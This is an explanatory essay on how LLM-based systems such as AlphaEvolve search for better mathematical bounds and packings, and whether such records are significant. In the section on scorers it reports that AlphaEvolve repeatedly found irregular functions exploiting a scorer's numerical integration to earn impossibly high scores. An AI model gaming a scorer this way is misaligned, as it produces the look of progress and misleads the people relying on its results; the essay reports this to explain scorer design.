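# Better bounds and constants as default targets for automated mathematical search

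## What a mathematical record is and how a program searches for one

A mathematical record is the best published value of a bound or constant, or the best published configuration of points or shapes, at a given date. Records exist because many quantities in mathematics have an exact definition but no known value. Nobody knows, for instance, how many equal balls can touch one ball of the same size in five-dimensional space without overlapping. Mathematicians have found an arrangement of 40 and proved that 45 will not fit, so the answer is somewhere from 40 to 44. Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao (2026) keep a public table of about a hundred such quantities in *Optimization Constants in Mathematics*. Each row lists the best lower and upper bounds, and contributors write in when either improves.

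Since 2023, programs built around large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and can write both prose and code, have improved some of these numbers. Records suit such programs because a computer can check and score a proposed arrangement of balls in a fraction of a second, which it cannot do for a new theory or a good definition. One worry is that a search system with no list of problems chosen by people might favor whatever it can score and produce small numerical improvements without end. A harsher view is that a better number is only an easy substitute for a result that matters, though a more favorable view is that some records have led to new mathematics. Judging between these views requires knowing what a record proves and how a program searches for one.

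### The two sides of a bound

A lower bound is a proved value that the unknown quantity cannot fall below, and an upper bound is a proved value that it cannot exceed. Both are easy to see for the kissing number of the plane, which is the largest number of circles of radius 1 that can touch a central circle of radius 1 without overlapping one another.

The centre of each outer circle lies at distance 2 from the middle, in the direction of some unit vector (an arrow of length 1). Two outer circles with directions u and v do not overlap when their centres are at least 2 apart. The squared distance between the centres is |2u − 2v|² = 8 − 8(u·v), where u·v is the inner product, which for unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The condition 8 − 8(u·v) ≥ 4 is therefore equivalent to u·v ≤ 1/2, an angle of at least 60 degrees. Among six vectors spaced 60 degrees apart, neighbours have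 inner product 1/2, vectors two places apart have −1/2, and opposite vectors have −1. All fifteen pairs satisfy the condition, so the kissing number of the plane is at least 6.

That list of six vectors is a witness, an explicit object that proves a bound when checked. Its fifteen inner products are the same whether it came from a geometer, a lucky guess or a program, so whoever checks it doesn't need to know its origin.

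The upper bound needs a different kind of argument because it is a claim about every possible arrangement. In this case the argument is short. Seven vectors would divide the full turn into seven angles adding up to 360 degrees, so at least one angle would be no more than 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. That is less than the required 60 degrees, so seven circles cannot fit. The upper and lower bounds are therefore both 6, and the six vectors are an extremiser, an object that attains the best possible value.

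In most open problems the upper and lower bounds don't meet, and improving each is a separate task. A witness proves a lower bound when the unknown quantity is a maximum, as here, and an upper bound when it is a minimum. A search that fails to find a better witness proves nothing about the other bound, however long it runs.

### Four kinds of target

The kissing number, which is defined the same way in every dimension, is one standard target for automated search, and packing is another. In a packing problem, the task may be to fit a given number of shapes into the smallest possible container, or to fill space with equal balls as densely as possible. The witness is the arrangement, and the number attached to it is the container's size or the density (the fraction of space the balls fill).

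In combinatorics, a cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points lie on a line. Three points lie on a line when they add up to zero in every coordinate, with arithmetic wrapping round at 3. For example, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of size 4 in two coordinates. Joining the coordinates of each point in one cap set to those of each point in another gives a new cap set. The set of size 4 therefore yields one of size 4 × 4 = 16 in four coordinates, 64 in six, and so on, so the largest cap sets grow at least as fast as 2ⁿ. In this way, one good finite example can improve a statement about all n. The true growth rate is called the cap set constant, and the April 2026 copy of *Optimization Constants in Mathematics* puts it between 2.2202 and 2.756.

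The last kind of target is the best constant in an inequality. The inequality holds for every function of a certain type, and the question is how far a number in it can be changed before the inequality fails for some function. Many recent records are of this kind, so it deserves a worked example.

### One constant worked through

Take a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its convolution with itself is (f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx, which spreads f out over the interval from −1/2 to 1/2. The first autocorrelation constant, C, is the largest number for which

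peak of f∗f ≥ C · (∫ f)²

holds for every such f. Put differently, each f has a ratio, the peak divided by the squared integral, and C is the lowest value that the ratio can approach. The constant has a use outside analysis. A g-Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no integer is the sum of two members in more than g ways, and *Grokability in five inequalities* (2026) explains that finding C is equivalent to finding how large such sets can be when g and the range of numbers both grow.

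The simplest choice is f = 1 on the whole interval. Then (f∗f)(t) is 1/2 − |t|, which peaks at 1/2 when t = 0. The integral of f is 1/2 and its square is 1/4, so the ratio of the peak to the squared integral is 2. This one function is enough to prove that C is at most 2.

We can also bound C from below. The function f∗f is zero outside an interval of length 1, and the area under it is (∫ f)², so its average height on that interval is also (∫ f)². For every admissible f, the peak is at least as high as the average, so C is at least 1. This bound is crude because it would be exact only if f∗f were perfectly flat.

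Giving f the heights 2 and 1 on the two halves of the interval lowers the ratio from 2 to 16/9, about 1.778. The function f(x) = 1/√(2x + 1/2), which grows without bound near the left end, does better. Its convolution with itself is constant at π/2 over half the range and then decreases. Since the integral of f is 1, the ratio is π/2, about 1.571. Mathematicians once conjectured that no function could beat this one. Matolcsi and Vinuesa (2009), in *Improved bounds on the supremum of autoconvolutions*, disproved the conjecture with explicit step functions that have more steps than the one above, and lowered the upper bound to 1.50992.

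The upper bound stayed there until 2025, when it was improved by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which an LLM writes and rewrites search programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report that AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that the step function behind an AlphaEvolve record had 600 steps, and lowers the bound slightly further. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) then lowered it to 1.50286 with a 30,000-step function. From 2009 to 2026 the upper bound fell by about 0.007.

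### Searching on the side that needs a proof

Fewer results are known for the lower bound on C. In *On suprema of autoconvolutions with an application to Sidon sets*, Cloninger and Steinerberger (2017) proved that C is at least 1.28 by replacing the problem with a simpler one that has finitely many cases. Their method should in principle get as close to the true value as one likes, but running time limits it in practice.

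Duality can turn even this side into a search for an object. Suppose someone wants the smallest value of 2x + 3y, where x and y are not negative and x + y ≥ 4. Infinitely many pairs are allowed, but doubling the condition gives 2x + 2y ≥ 8 for all of them. Adding y cannot make the left side smaller, so 2x + 3y is also at least 8. The multiplier 2 is a dual certificate, a single number that proves a claim about every allowed pair and that anyone can check without trusting the person who found it.

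The autocorrelation problem isn't of this type, because it multiplies f by itself, so one first relaxes it. One describes f by a finite list of numbers, such as its Fourier coefficients, and writes down conditions that every admissible f satisfies and that together make a convex problem (one in which any local minimum is the true minimum). Some lists will meet the conditions without coming from any admissible f. Because the relaxed problem includes these extra lists, its minimum may be too low but is never too high, and a dual certificate for it gives a valid lower bound on C. The skill lies in finding further conditions that exclude the extra lists.

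Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, used a pair of LLM agents for that task. One proposed new conditions with proofs and solved the resulting problem, while the other checked the proofs and looked for a function that would violate a condition. A person reviewed and trimmed their output. The lower bound rose from 1.28 to 1.2937, nearly twice as far as the upper bound has moved since 2009, though far fewer people had worked on the lower bound. Tutunov, Maraval and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based and Sample-Efficient AI-Assisted Math Discovery in Sphere Packing*, searched over semidefinite programs (convex problems in matrices, each of which yields an upper bound on packing density). Although solving one candidate can take days, they lowered the record in twelve different dimensions, including dimension four, where it fell from 0.63610733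 to 0.63610277.

This side has a risk that witnesses don't. If a condition is false, meaning that some genuine function violates it, the collection shrinks too far and the bound goes up, so the mistake looks like progress. Kim and Pilanci certify the final arithmetic rigorously, but the evidence that the conditions are valid is a set of proofs that people have read and no proof assistant has checked.

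### Propose, score, keep

Most of the record-breaking has come from finding better witnesses with a simple search loop. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in 2023, ran one version of this loop and found new cap sets. AlphaEvolve runs a larger version. Both need a scorer, a program usually written by a person, which checks a candidate and returns a number measuring how good it is.

For the autocorrelation constant the scorer fits on one line. If f has n equal steps with heights h₁ to hₙ, then *EvoDuet* (2026) gives the ratio as

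2n × (largest entry of h∗h) / (h₁ + … + hₙ)²

where each entry of h∗h adds up the products hᵢhⱼ for which i + j has a given value. With all heights equal, the largest entry is n, the sum squared is n², and the score is 2, as before.

Suppose the first program in the pool returns n equal heights. The system shows this program and its score to the LLM and asks for a changed version. The LLM might write one in which the heights fall from left to right. The system runs the new program to get a list of heights, and the scorer rates the list. If the score is, say, 1.7, the program joins the pool and the equal-heights version soon drops out. In the next round the system shows the LLM a few of the better programs and asks again. New versions therefore come only from good programs, each of which may be used many times. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, somebody compares the best score with the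 published record.

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, needed a scorer that finished within about twenty minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from small LLMs. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, can spend hours on one evaluation, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. Georgiev and colleagues found that including an expert's hints in AlphaEvolve's prompt nearly always improved the outcome. On the autocorrelation problem, it got its best result after they suggested a Newton-type method from the earlier literature.

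The loop works only if the score is graded, meaning that it distinguishes a slightly better candidate from a slightly worse one instead of just passing or failing each. On the autocorrelation problem, two steps with heights 1 and 0.8 score about 1.975, and heights 1 and 0.5 score about 1.778, so the search can move gradually toward lower scores. Kissing configurations have no natural grading, because an arrangement of a given number of spheres either fits or doesn't. Georgiev and colleagues devised a score that adds a penalty of 2 − d for every pair of spheres whose centres are at a distance d less than 2. A total of zero means the configuration is valid. Seven evenly spaced circles in the plane get a penalty of about 1.85. The angle count proves that no arrangement of seven circles can bring the penalty to zero, which a failed search could not prove.

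What happens without a grading is visible in a run that *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports. The target was the lower bound on Korenblum's constant, a number from complex analysis, and each candidate had to contain a proof that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, would accept. The search began from the published bound of 0.3554. Of 103 programs, 88 scored exactly 0.3554, 15 failed, and none did better. The LLM kept returning the same proof with cosmetic edits. It was one run, with the model's tools switched off, so I wouldn't

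 lean on it too hard, but the reason is plain enough: a small edit to a proof hardly ever gives a slightly better constant.

A scorer can also be wrong, and a search will find candidates that it scores too highly. Georgiev and colleagues began their project with a related problem, the minimum-autocorrelation constant, and let AlphaEvolve propose any function. It always ended up with a wildly irregular function that exploited the scorer's numerical integration and earned an impossibly high score. Restricting candidates to step functions of fixed width, as they did on their later autocorrelation problems, prevents this particular exploit. *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (2026) takes a stricter approach to the first problem, giving an explicit function with a short certificate in exact arithmetic.

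### Why evolve programs instead of coordinates

One reason to have the LLM write programs is that the older method, local search, can easily get stuck. Local search works on the object directly. It changes one height or moves one sphere, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Each step takes very little compute, but the search can reach a list of numbers that every small change makes worse, even though a much better list lies far away.

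A small change to a program can greatly change the object it describes. "Place six points at equal angles" is one line of code, and changing the six to a twelve changes nearly the whole arrangement while keeping it symmetric. A search over coordinates would have to find that symmetry one number at a time. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of searching for a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no cycles of length three or four. The best one, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description in code. The many mediocre graphs where a local search would get stuck probably have no short description, so a search among short programs tends to skip them.

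An LLM call takes far more computation than a small change to a number, so local search is hard to beat on problems with a fast scorer. AlphaEvolve can combine the two in what its users call search mode, where each evolving program searches for a good object instead of constructing one directly. The program starts from the best object so far and runs for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds. Its score is that of the best object it finds. One LLM call can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. Programs that survive early in a run tend to explore widely, while later ones make fine adjustments.

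Much of the argument from simplicity does not apply to search mode. Whether or not the program is readable, its output is a list of coordinates, and the best lists for the autocorrelation problems are so irregular that Georgiev and colleagues found some of them difficult even to plot. To look for patterns, they used a second setting, generaliser mode, in which one program must produce a good object for many sizes n and the score is an average over all of them. A program can't do well by memorising one list. Getting results is also harder in this mode, and search mode was the standard choice when the aim was just a good construction.

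The second autocorrelation constant shows how far a list of coordinates can be from the answer. The problem asks how close f∗f can come to having a flat top and vertical sides. The score is at most 1, higher is better, and a plain box scores 2/3. *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality* (Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić, 2026) lists the records: 0.8825 in 2002, 0.8962 from AlphaEvolve with 50 steps in May 2025, 0.961 with 50,000 steps that November, and 0.96366 in November 2026 after a series of gains in the third decimal place or beyond. Nobody could tell from those numbers whether the upper limit was 0.97 or 1. The paper proves that it is exactly 1, with an argument developed from chats with OpenAI's models and checked in Lean. No function attains this value, because f∗f is always continuous and can't have vertical sides, so a search has no extremiser to find.

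The construction depends on one whole number, m, and can be written down in a few lines. At m = 1000 its score is provably above 0.99, but the function has more than 10 to the power 10²⁶ steps, so a program that scores a function by going through its heights could never finish.

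## The case that automated search drifts toward records

Drift is the claimed tendency of a search system to settle on records when it has no curated list of problems that people think are worth solving. The argument for drift starts from the premise that a search loop can find only what its scorer can rate. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but several people hold parts of it.

### The argument, premise by premise

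An automated search that proposes candidates, scores them and keeps the best needs a way to rank them. Without one, a program can only accumulate output. The logician Hao Wang had this problem in the late 1950s. *Automated conjecturing in mathematics with TxGraffiti* (2024) recounts that his Program II generated large numbers of statements in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), and that the hard part was finding the mathematically interesting ones.

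A graded score also guides the search, whereas a pass-or-fail score mostly doesn't, as in the run on Korenblum's constant that never got past the published bound. Many searches for records come with a graded score, and it is easy to devise one for others. A new definition has no such score, and a partial proof usually doesn't either.

The novelty of a better bound is also easy to check. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a short program can check. On the problems that ask for a better bound, a candidate passes if it strictly beats the best published value, and a larger improvement ranks higher. To check that a theorem or definition is new, somebody has to search the literature, where the same idea may appear in an old paper under another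 name.

There are also many records to pursue. Every dimension has a kissing number, every number of circles has a best packing in a square, and most of these optima are unproven. When a constant can take any real value, a single problem can yield a new record each time someone gains another decimal place. No function attains the limit for the second autocorrelation constant, so every record leaves room for a better one. Kissing numbers are whole numbers, so each improvement is at least 1 and any one dimension can yield only a few records.

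Finally, a record is easy to announce, because the old and new numbers fit in a headline and a reader who knows nothing about the subject can see which is bigger.

The premises about scores are facts about search and would hold even if nobody funded or reported it. Those about published tables and unproved optima are facts about mathematics and its literature. Only the premise that records are easy to announce concerns the people who fund and report the work.

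Suppose a system divides its effort between proving theorems and improving bounds, and shifts effort toward whatever has been succeeding. In 100 attempts at each, it proves one theorem and improves 20 bounds. If every success counts the same, nearly all the effort soon goes to bounds, though nobody asked for that. If a theorem counts for more than 20 improvements, the effort shifts to theorems instead. The argument therefore also assumes that nobody sets these weights, or that whoever sets them undervalues theorems. I think this assumption is the weakest point in the argument, because it depends partly on people and nothing about search makes it true.

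There is evidence on publicity, but it concerns mathematics in general. In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*, the journalist Howlett remarks that AI companies have "fixated on mathematics" as a way to prove that LLMs can think. Willison (2026) notes that when OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade, it said that each cost under $2,000 but not how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. That announcement counts against the premise about headlines, because a company that can solve a famous old problem has something better to announce than an improvement in the fourth decimal place of a constant.

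Willison also quotes a prompt from another project, in which the user tells the model, "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The "again" may mean the model had pursued easy results before. But this is only one prompt, and easy results aren't necessarily records.

### The keys under the streetlight

The closest thing to a published version of this argument is a comparison by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, quotes it from an email Newport sent him after an OpenAI model found a counterexample to an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Newport compares AI companies to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he dropped them somewhere else. He thinks the companies' most impressive results come from the few areas that suit LLMs, namely mathematics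 and computer coding. Because academic mathematics is a tiny market, he concludes that a company with a more generally brilliant model would show it off on work that earns its customers money.

Newport's streetlight comparison therefore applies to whole fields. It could be extended to say that records are the best-lit part of mathematics, but he doesn't do so, and the result he was discussing refuted a conjecture that most experts had believed.

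A milder version of this view appears in OpenAI's (2026) summary of a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer. They discussed how AI can help with "long-tail" problems, the many questions that get little attention, especially where verification is strong. According to the summary, frontier research still depends on human judgment and careful goal-setting. If so, a system without a person to set its goals would be left to pursue whatever it can verify. That is close to the drift claim, though the summary does not report either man drawing this conclusion.

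### AM, a program with an agenda

The claim of drift applies to systems that choose their own subjects, as a few old programs did. Douglas Lenat built one of them, AM, for his 1976 thesis, and gave it no target or table of best values. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how AM began with about 250 heuristics (rules of thumb for what to try next) and incomplete descriptions of elementary ideas about sets. The heuristics put small tasks on an agenda, with reasons for doing each, and AM took the task with the best reasons. Carrying out a task could produce examples, a conjecture or a new concept, which gave the heuristics more to work on.

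One of AM's heuristics was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a number's divisors, this heuristic led it to numbers with very few of them. No number had zero divisors, and only 1 had exactly one. AM grouped the numbers with exactly two, which a user then renamed "primes", and found that the numbers with three all seemed to be squares of primes.

The same focus on extremes led AM to numbers with unusually many divisors. It defined a number as maximally divisible if it has more divisors than every smaller number, so the list begins 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24. When AM factored these numbers into primes, the exponents shrank as the primes grew. This happens because raising the exponent of a prime p from e to e + 1 multiplies the number of divisors by (e + 2)/(e + 1) but also makes the number p times larger. Keeping (e + 1) × log p roughly equal across the primes gives the most divisors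 for a number's size. For 5040 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5 × 7, which has 60 divisors, the four products are about 3.5, 3.3, 3.2 and 3.9.

Lenat developed the theory by hand. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), his assessment of the program, he reports that Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915 and found the same regularity. Lenat had not known about this work, AM had no information about it, and there was no table of definitions in which to look it up.

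This episode is the closest AM came to searching for records. Each maximally divisible number has more divisors than any smaller number, and nobody had told AM to study such numbers. But AM turned them into a concept and looked for a pattern among them, rather than for ever larger examples.

AM did tend to repeat itself. It composed the operation "Compose" with itself, then composed the result with itself, which produced an almost useless operation that takes five other operations as input. Lenat also warns that such a program might keep conjecturing near-identical facts, such as the entries of the multiplication table. By his count, AM defined about 200 new concepts, of which about 130 were defensible, including about two dozen significant ones, and the other 60 or 70 were "real losers".

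AM stopped making progress because its heuristics suited sets and simple arithmetic, and it had no way to write good new ones for the subjects it reached. Lenat and Brown report in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that getting a program to discover heuristics was much harder than they had expected. Haase (1987) observes in *Discovery Systems* that the generation of automated super-mathematicians AM seemed to promise never appeared.

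AM supports the general worry that a system left alone will repeat whatever its rules reward. It gives little support to the claim about records, because its rules rewarded new concepts and connections, and it ran out of useful things to do. Some human taste also guided the program from the start, since Lenat describes its heuristics as "compiled hindsight" from mathematicians.

### Graffiti and the flood of inequalities

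Siemion Fajtlowicz's mid-1980s program Graffiti is a better test because its conjectures were themselves bounds. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, and an invariant is a number computed from the graph, such as the largest number of lines that meet at one point. According to DeLaVina's *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, the program worked from a table with a row for each graph and a column for each invariant. It generated inequalities between invariants, of the forms I ≤ J, I ≤ J + K and I + J ≤ K + L, and kept those that no graph in the table contradicted.

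Inequalities of this kind are plentiful. With 20 invariants and the constant 1, there are more than 50,000 ways to fill in the last form. Many of the survivors are true and worthless, so over half of the early program consisted of filters:

- If A ≤ B and B ≤ C are on the list, a filter called *irin* deletes A ≤ C, which follows from them.
- *Cncl* deletes I ≤ J + K when I is already always smaller than J or K alone, and treats the four-term form in the same way.
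- *Echo* deletes a statement about a special class of graphs if it also holds for a wider class.
- *Beagle* favors inequalities between unlike quantities. It places invariants on a family tree, where the smallest and largest degrees of a graph are close relatives, and measures how far apart they are.

DeLaVina ran the old program on 164 graphs and 19 invariants. It found 52 inequalities that held for every graph, and *irin* cut them to 23. She judged six of those interesting. One was open as far as she knew, Graffiti had already made two, and the other three were easy to prove and already in the literature.

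In 1990 Fajtlowicz made a version of the program called Forever, which built more complicated algebraic expressions and ran without a stopping rule. It still used *echo* and *beagle*. When DeLaVina later ran it for about an hour, it made 374 conjectures, including false and trivial ones. A successor called Whatever, which also invented its own classes of graphs, made even more. Fajtlowicz soon gave up both versions.

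His replacement, the Dalmatian heuristic, checks whether a candidate adds information before checking whether it is correct. Suppose the table holds three graphs on which the chosen invariant equals 3, 4 and 6, and the program has already accepted a lower bound that gives 3, 2 and 4. A candidate that gives 2, 2 and 3 holds for all three graphs but improves on the accepted bound for none of them, so the program drops it. A candidate that gives 1, 4 and 5 is sharper on the second and third graphs, so the program adds it to the list. The program stops when, for every graph, at least one accepted bound equals the invariant. In this example it continues, because the best bound for the third graph is 5 and the invariant is 6.

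This test is much like checking a new bound against a table of records. Larson and Van Cleemput, who rebuilt the heuristic, note that it works for real-number invariants of any objects, not just graphs. Graffiti therefore supports two premises of the drift argument, that testing for novelty can take little computation and that there is an enormous supply of things to test. It also shows how a designer can limit the output. Unlike Forever, which had no end, Dalmatian stops once its bounds are exact on the graphs in its table.

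Graffiti's conjectures are also more general than typical records. One states that the radius of every connected graph is at most its independence number. The radius is the distance from the most central vertex to the vertex farthest from it, and the independence number is the size of the largest set of vertices with no two joined. People have since proved this conjecture. Others failed, and part of the sorting could be automated. *A Computational Attack on the Conjectures of Graffiti* describes testing over 200 conjectures on all graphs with up to ten vertices. By DeLaVina's count, Graffiti's conjectures inspired about eighty papers, but Fajtlowicz had first held many conjectures back, partly because, he explained, "I can't estimate their value".

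### Formulas for constants

The Ramanujan Machine, a more recent project, uses computers to look for formulas that equal constants such as π and e. The basic method is to try many formulas of one shape, calculate each to some number of digits, and keep those that match. For example, take

3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))).

Cutting the continued fraction off after one, two, three and four levels gives 3, 2.75, 2.7222 and 2.71875, and the values approach e, which is 2.71828 to five places. Agreement to hundreds of digits is strong evidence that a formula is exact, but not a proof.

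*The Ramanujan Challenge* (2026), the Ramanujan Machine's contest to test AI on formulas of this kind, explains that the formulas are attractive because anyone can check them numerically to any precision, while proving them may take mathematics that isn't obvious. The organisers accepted only proofs or reproducible symbolic derivations as solutions, and gave computer-checked proofs the highest priority.

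The project fits the part of the drift argument about easy checks and an endless supply of targets. But an exact formula for a constant is either right or wrong, so it can't be improved in small steps as a bound can. Most HorizonMath problems also ask for an exact expression, and fewer ask for a better bound. Ease of checking therefore draws people toward several kinds of target, including records. Computer-checked proof, which doesn't require a number, may be another.

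### People prefer tractable questions too

One objection is that human mathematicians also work on what they can solve. They built the tables of bounds, and Matolcsi and Vinuesa lowered the autocorrelation bound in 2009 without an LLM. If a preference for tractable problems is harmless in people, it is hard to see why it should be a defect in a program.

The reply is right about the preference, and it defeats any version of the argument in which machines have a special liking for easy problems. But a mathematician who spends a year on the third decimal place gives up whatever else that year could have produced, and so has a reason to ask whether the digit is worth it. A program can make another attempt with little effort, so the question may never come up. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whom Marcus quotes on the Erdős counterexample, credits AI's surprising results to "persevering down the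 paths that a human may have dismissed". He means it as praise, and in that case the persistence refuted a famous conjecture, but it would work equally well for slightly improving a constant.

Human impatience can also reflect poor judgment. In a draft passage omitted from *Evaluating AM*, Lenat admits that he disliked AM spending so much time on numbers with many divisors because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. He also describes two rules he used to manage the program's repetitive spells. One gave extra priority to tasks like the one AM had just done, and the other interrupted AM when its behavior became too regular. Without a rule like the second, a search for records will continue until its budget runs out, whereas a mathematician may get bored and stop.

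## The case that records are cheap proxies for significance

A record can be true and new without being significant, which means having further worth to mathematics through its method, generality, explanation, connections or use. The argument against automated records is that a better bound used to be good evidence of significance, and automated search has weakened that evidence by making better bounds easier to find. The argument applies whether programs tend to produce records without being told to or people set records as the target.

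### Goodhart's law and the value of a record

Nobody can measure significance, so people use a proxy, which is something they can measure instead. A better bound was a reasonable proxy when finding one usually took years of thought. Earlier mathematicians had already pushed the known methods about as far as they would go, so anyone who improved a bound had often found a new method that others could use on other problems.

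A program that works directly on a bound or constant can improve it without any new method. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school that drills its pupils on past exam papers can raise their marks without teaching them much more of the subject, which makes the marks a less useful guide for parents.

To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose mathematicians publish 10 records a year in some field, and 2 of them (20%) need a new method. Programs then add 200 records, nearly all found by tuning, and only 2 of the 200 need a new method. The field now has 4 such records out of 210, or about 2%. It is better off, with four new methods instead of two, but someone who picks records at random now has to read about 52 on average for every new method, up from 5.

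The actual figures could be very different. The argument holds only if records are easy to produce and most of the easy ones come from tuning.

### What a record costs

Circle packing gives the clearest figures for what a record costs. Most of these systems try the version in which N circles of any sizes are placed in a square of side 1, without overlaps, to maximize the sum of their radii. Packomania, a website Eckard Specht has maintained since 1998, lists the best known sum for each N.

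In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) used a commercial LLM and a home computer to search for better packings at twelve values of N, the number of circles. The search improved ten of the twelve Packomania entries, all with N between 101 and 114, by 2.4% to 5.4%. The LLM cost $27.72, and Sander reports that Packomania accepted the results.

Even that price overstates the cost of beating the old records, because the program that Sander's system started with beat all ten before the LLM had proposed any changes. It was an ordinary optimiser that tried many random layouts, pushed overlapping circles apart, and calculated the best radii for the resulting centres. It produced roughly three-quarters of the total gain by itself. The first $5 of LLM spending added nearly all the rest, and the last $22.76 added 0.02 to a combined total of almost 60.

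The IT company Cognizant describes a similar case in *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026). Its coding agent raised the total for 27 circles from 2.685350 to 2.685979, or about 0.023%, and beat an entry that had stood since 2011. The new packing differs in structure from the old one, with a single larger circle on the diagonal where the old packing had a matched pair on either side.

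Cognizant then ran every version of the agent's solver fifty times. The first version, which cost about $2.48 to produce, already reached the record in five runs (10%). After about $12 more of self-improvement, the solver reached it in seven (14%), a difference that could easily be luck.

### How hard had anyone tried?

A gain of 5% may look better than a gain of 0.023% only because the old entry was poor. Several of Packomania's old totals for Sander's targets were poor. A tiny extra circle always fits in a gap in a packing of 101 circles, so the best total for 102 must be larger than the best total for 101. Yet the old entry was 5.164 for 101 circles and only 5.055 for 102. The entries for 103, 105 and 106 were also below 5.164. Anyone could have beaten these four of the ten old records by adding tiny circles to the gaps in the old 101-circle packing.

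There is also a simple upper bound to compare against, which Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, use to help their solvers. The circles' total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, cannot exceed the square's area of 1. For a given sum of squares, the radii add up to the most when they are all equal. Together these facts give

sum of radii ≤ √(N/π).

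For 32 circles the bound is 3.19, and the best known total is about 8% below it. For 102 circles the bound is 5.70. The old entry was 11% below it, and Sander's is 7% below. Smaller circles waste less room at the edges, so the gap should shrink as the number of circles grows. The old entry's wider gap at 102 circles was therefore a sign that few people had worked on it.

The age of a record is weak evidence too. Cantrell's 27-circle packing lasted fifteen years, but that could mean it was hard to beat or that hardly anyone tried. A solver that cost $2.48 could beat it one time in ten.

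The 26-circle entry is a better example of a tested record. AlphaEvolve raised it from 2.634 to 2.63586 in 2025. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), about a similar system from Sakana AI, reports passing that value in fewer than 150 program evaluations and reaching a best total of 2.63598. *optimize_anything* (2026) also reports 2.63598. Cognizant's agent matched that figure, and Sander's system didn't beat it. So many systems have stopped in the same place that there is probably very little left to gain, although nobody has proved it.

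### Gains in the sixth decimal place

On other problems that many systems have tried, the gains have become tiny. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that EinsteinArena, a public leaderboard where AI agents compete and share notes, had produced eleven new best results by May 2026. The gains were uneven, as six of these results show.

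| Problem | Previous best | EinsteinArena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 circles in a rectangle | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 | 0.000005% |
| Tammes problem, 50 points | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 | 0.00004% |
| First autocorrelation constant | 1.5028629 | 1.5028609 | 0.0001% |
| Erdős minimum overlap | 0.380876 | 0.380871 | 0.001% |
| Flat polynomials, degree 69 | 1.34093 | 1.28093 | 4.5% |
| Prime number theorem | 0.92129 | 0.99490 | 8.0% |

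The Tammes problem is to spread points over a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The Erdős problem is to find how little a function must overlap with shifted copies of its complement. The records for both improved only in the sixth or seventh decimal place, as did those for the rectangle and the autocorrelation constant.

The largest percentage gain in the table, 8%, is on a problem for which people already had substantially better solutions. Bianchi and colleagues included it because those solutions showed that the agents had plenty of room to improve. The 8% is measured against AlphaEvolve's earlier score, and the result does not beat the best published value, so a large gain can be less significant than a small one.

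Some of the digits also come almost entirely from more computing. On the second autocorrelation constant, the agents increased the number of steps from 50,000 to 100,000 and then 400,000, refining the heights each time, and the score rose only from 0.9610 to 0.9626.

### Ordinary optimisers on the same problems

If standard software can find the same records, the records are poor evidence of anything new in the search. Berthold and colleagues tested this with two general-purpose solvers, the open-source SCIP and the commercial FICO Xpress. These global solvers divide the possible layouts into regions, calculate a limit on how good any layout in each region could be, and discard regions that cannot beat the best layout found so far. They need a description of the problem but no LLM or packing-specific method. A typical run lasted up to 10,000 seconds, after 5,000 seconds of local searches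 from random starting points.

For 32 circles in a square, the solvers reached 2.93957, against AlphaEvolve's 2.93794, and they matched the best known packings for almost every other number of circles. They also improved two packings of equal circles in an ellipse, a problem on which nobody had reported a better solution since 2007. The smallest known ellipse area fell from 12.403π to 12.271π for nine circles and from 19.824π to 19.763π for fifteen, both with new layouts. Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Xpress, so they have a reason to want this result, but the coordinates are public and anyone can check them.

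The expertise went into describing the problem. To pack circles in an ellipse, the authors had to find a new way to express the condition that a circle lies inside the ellipse, in a form the solvers could use. They also point out that when other researchers ran OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, the LLM ended up calling a standard optimiser from a Python library.

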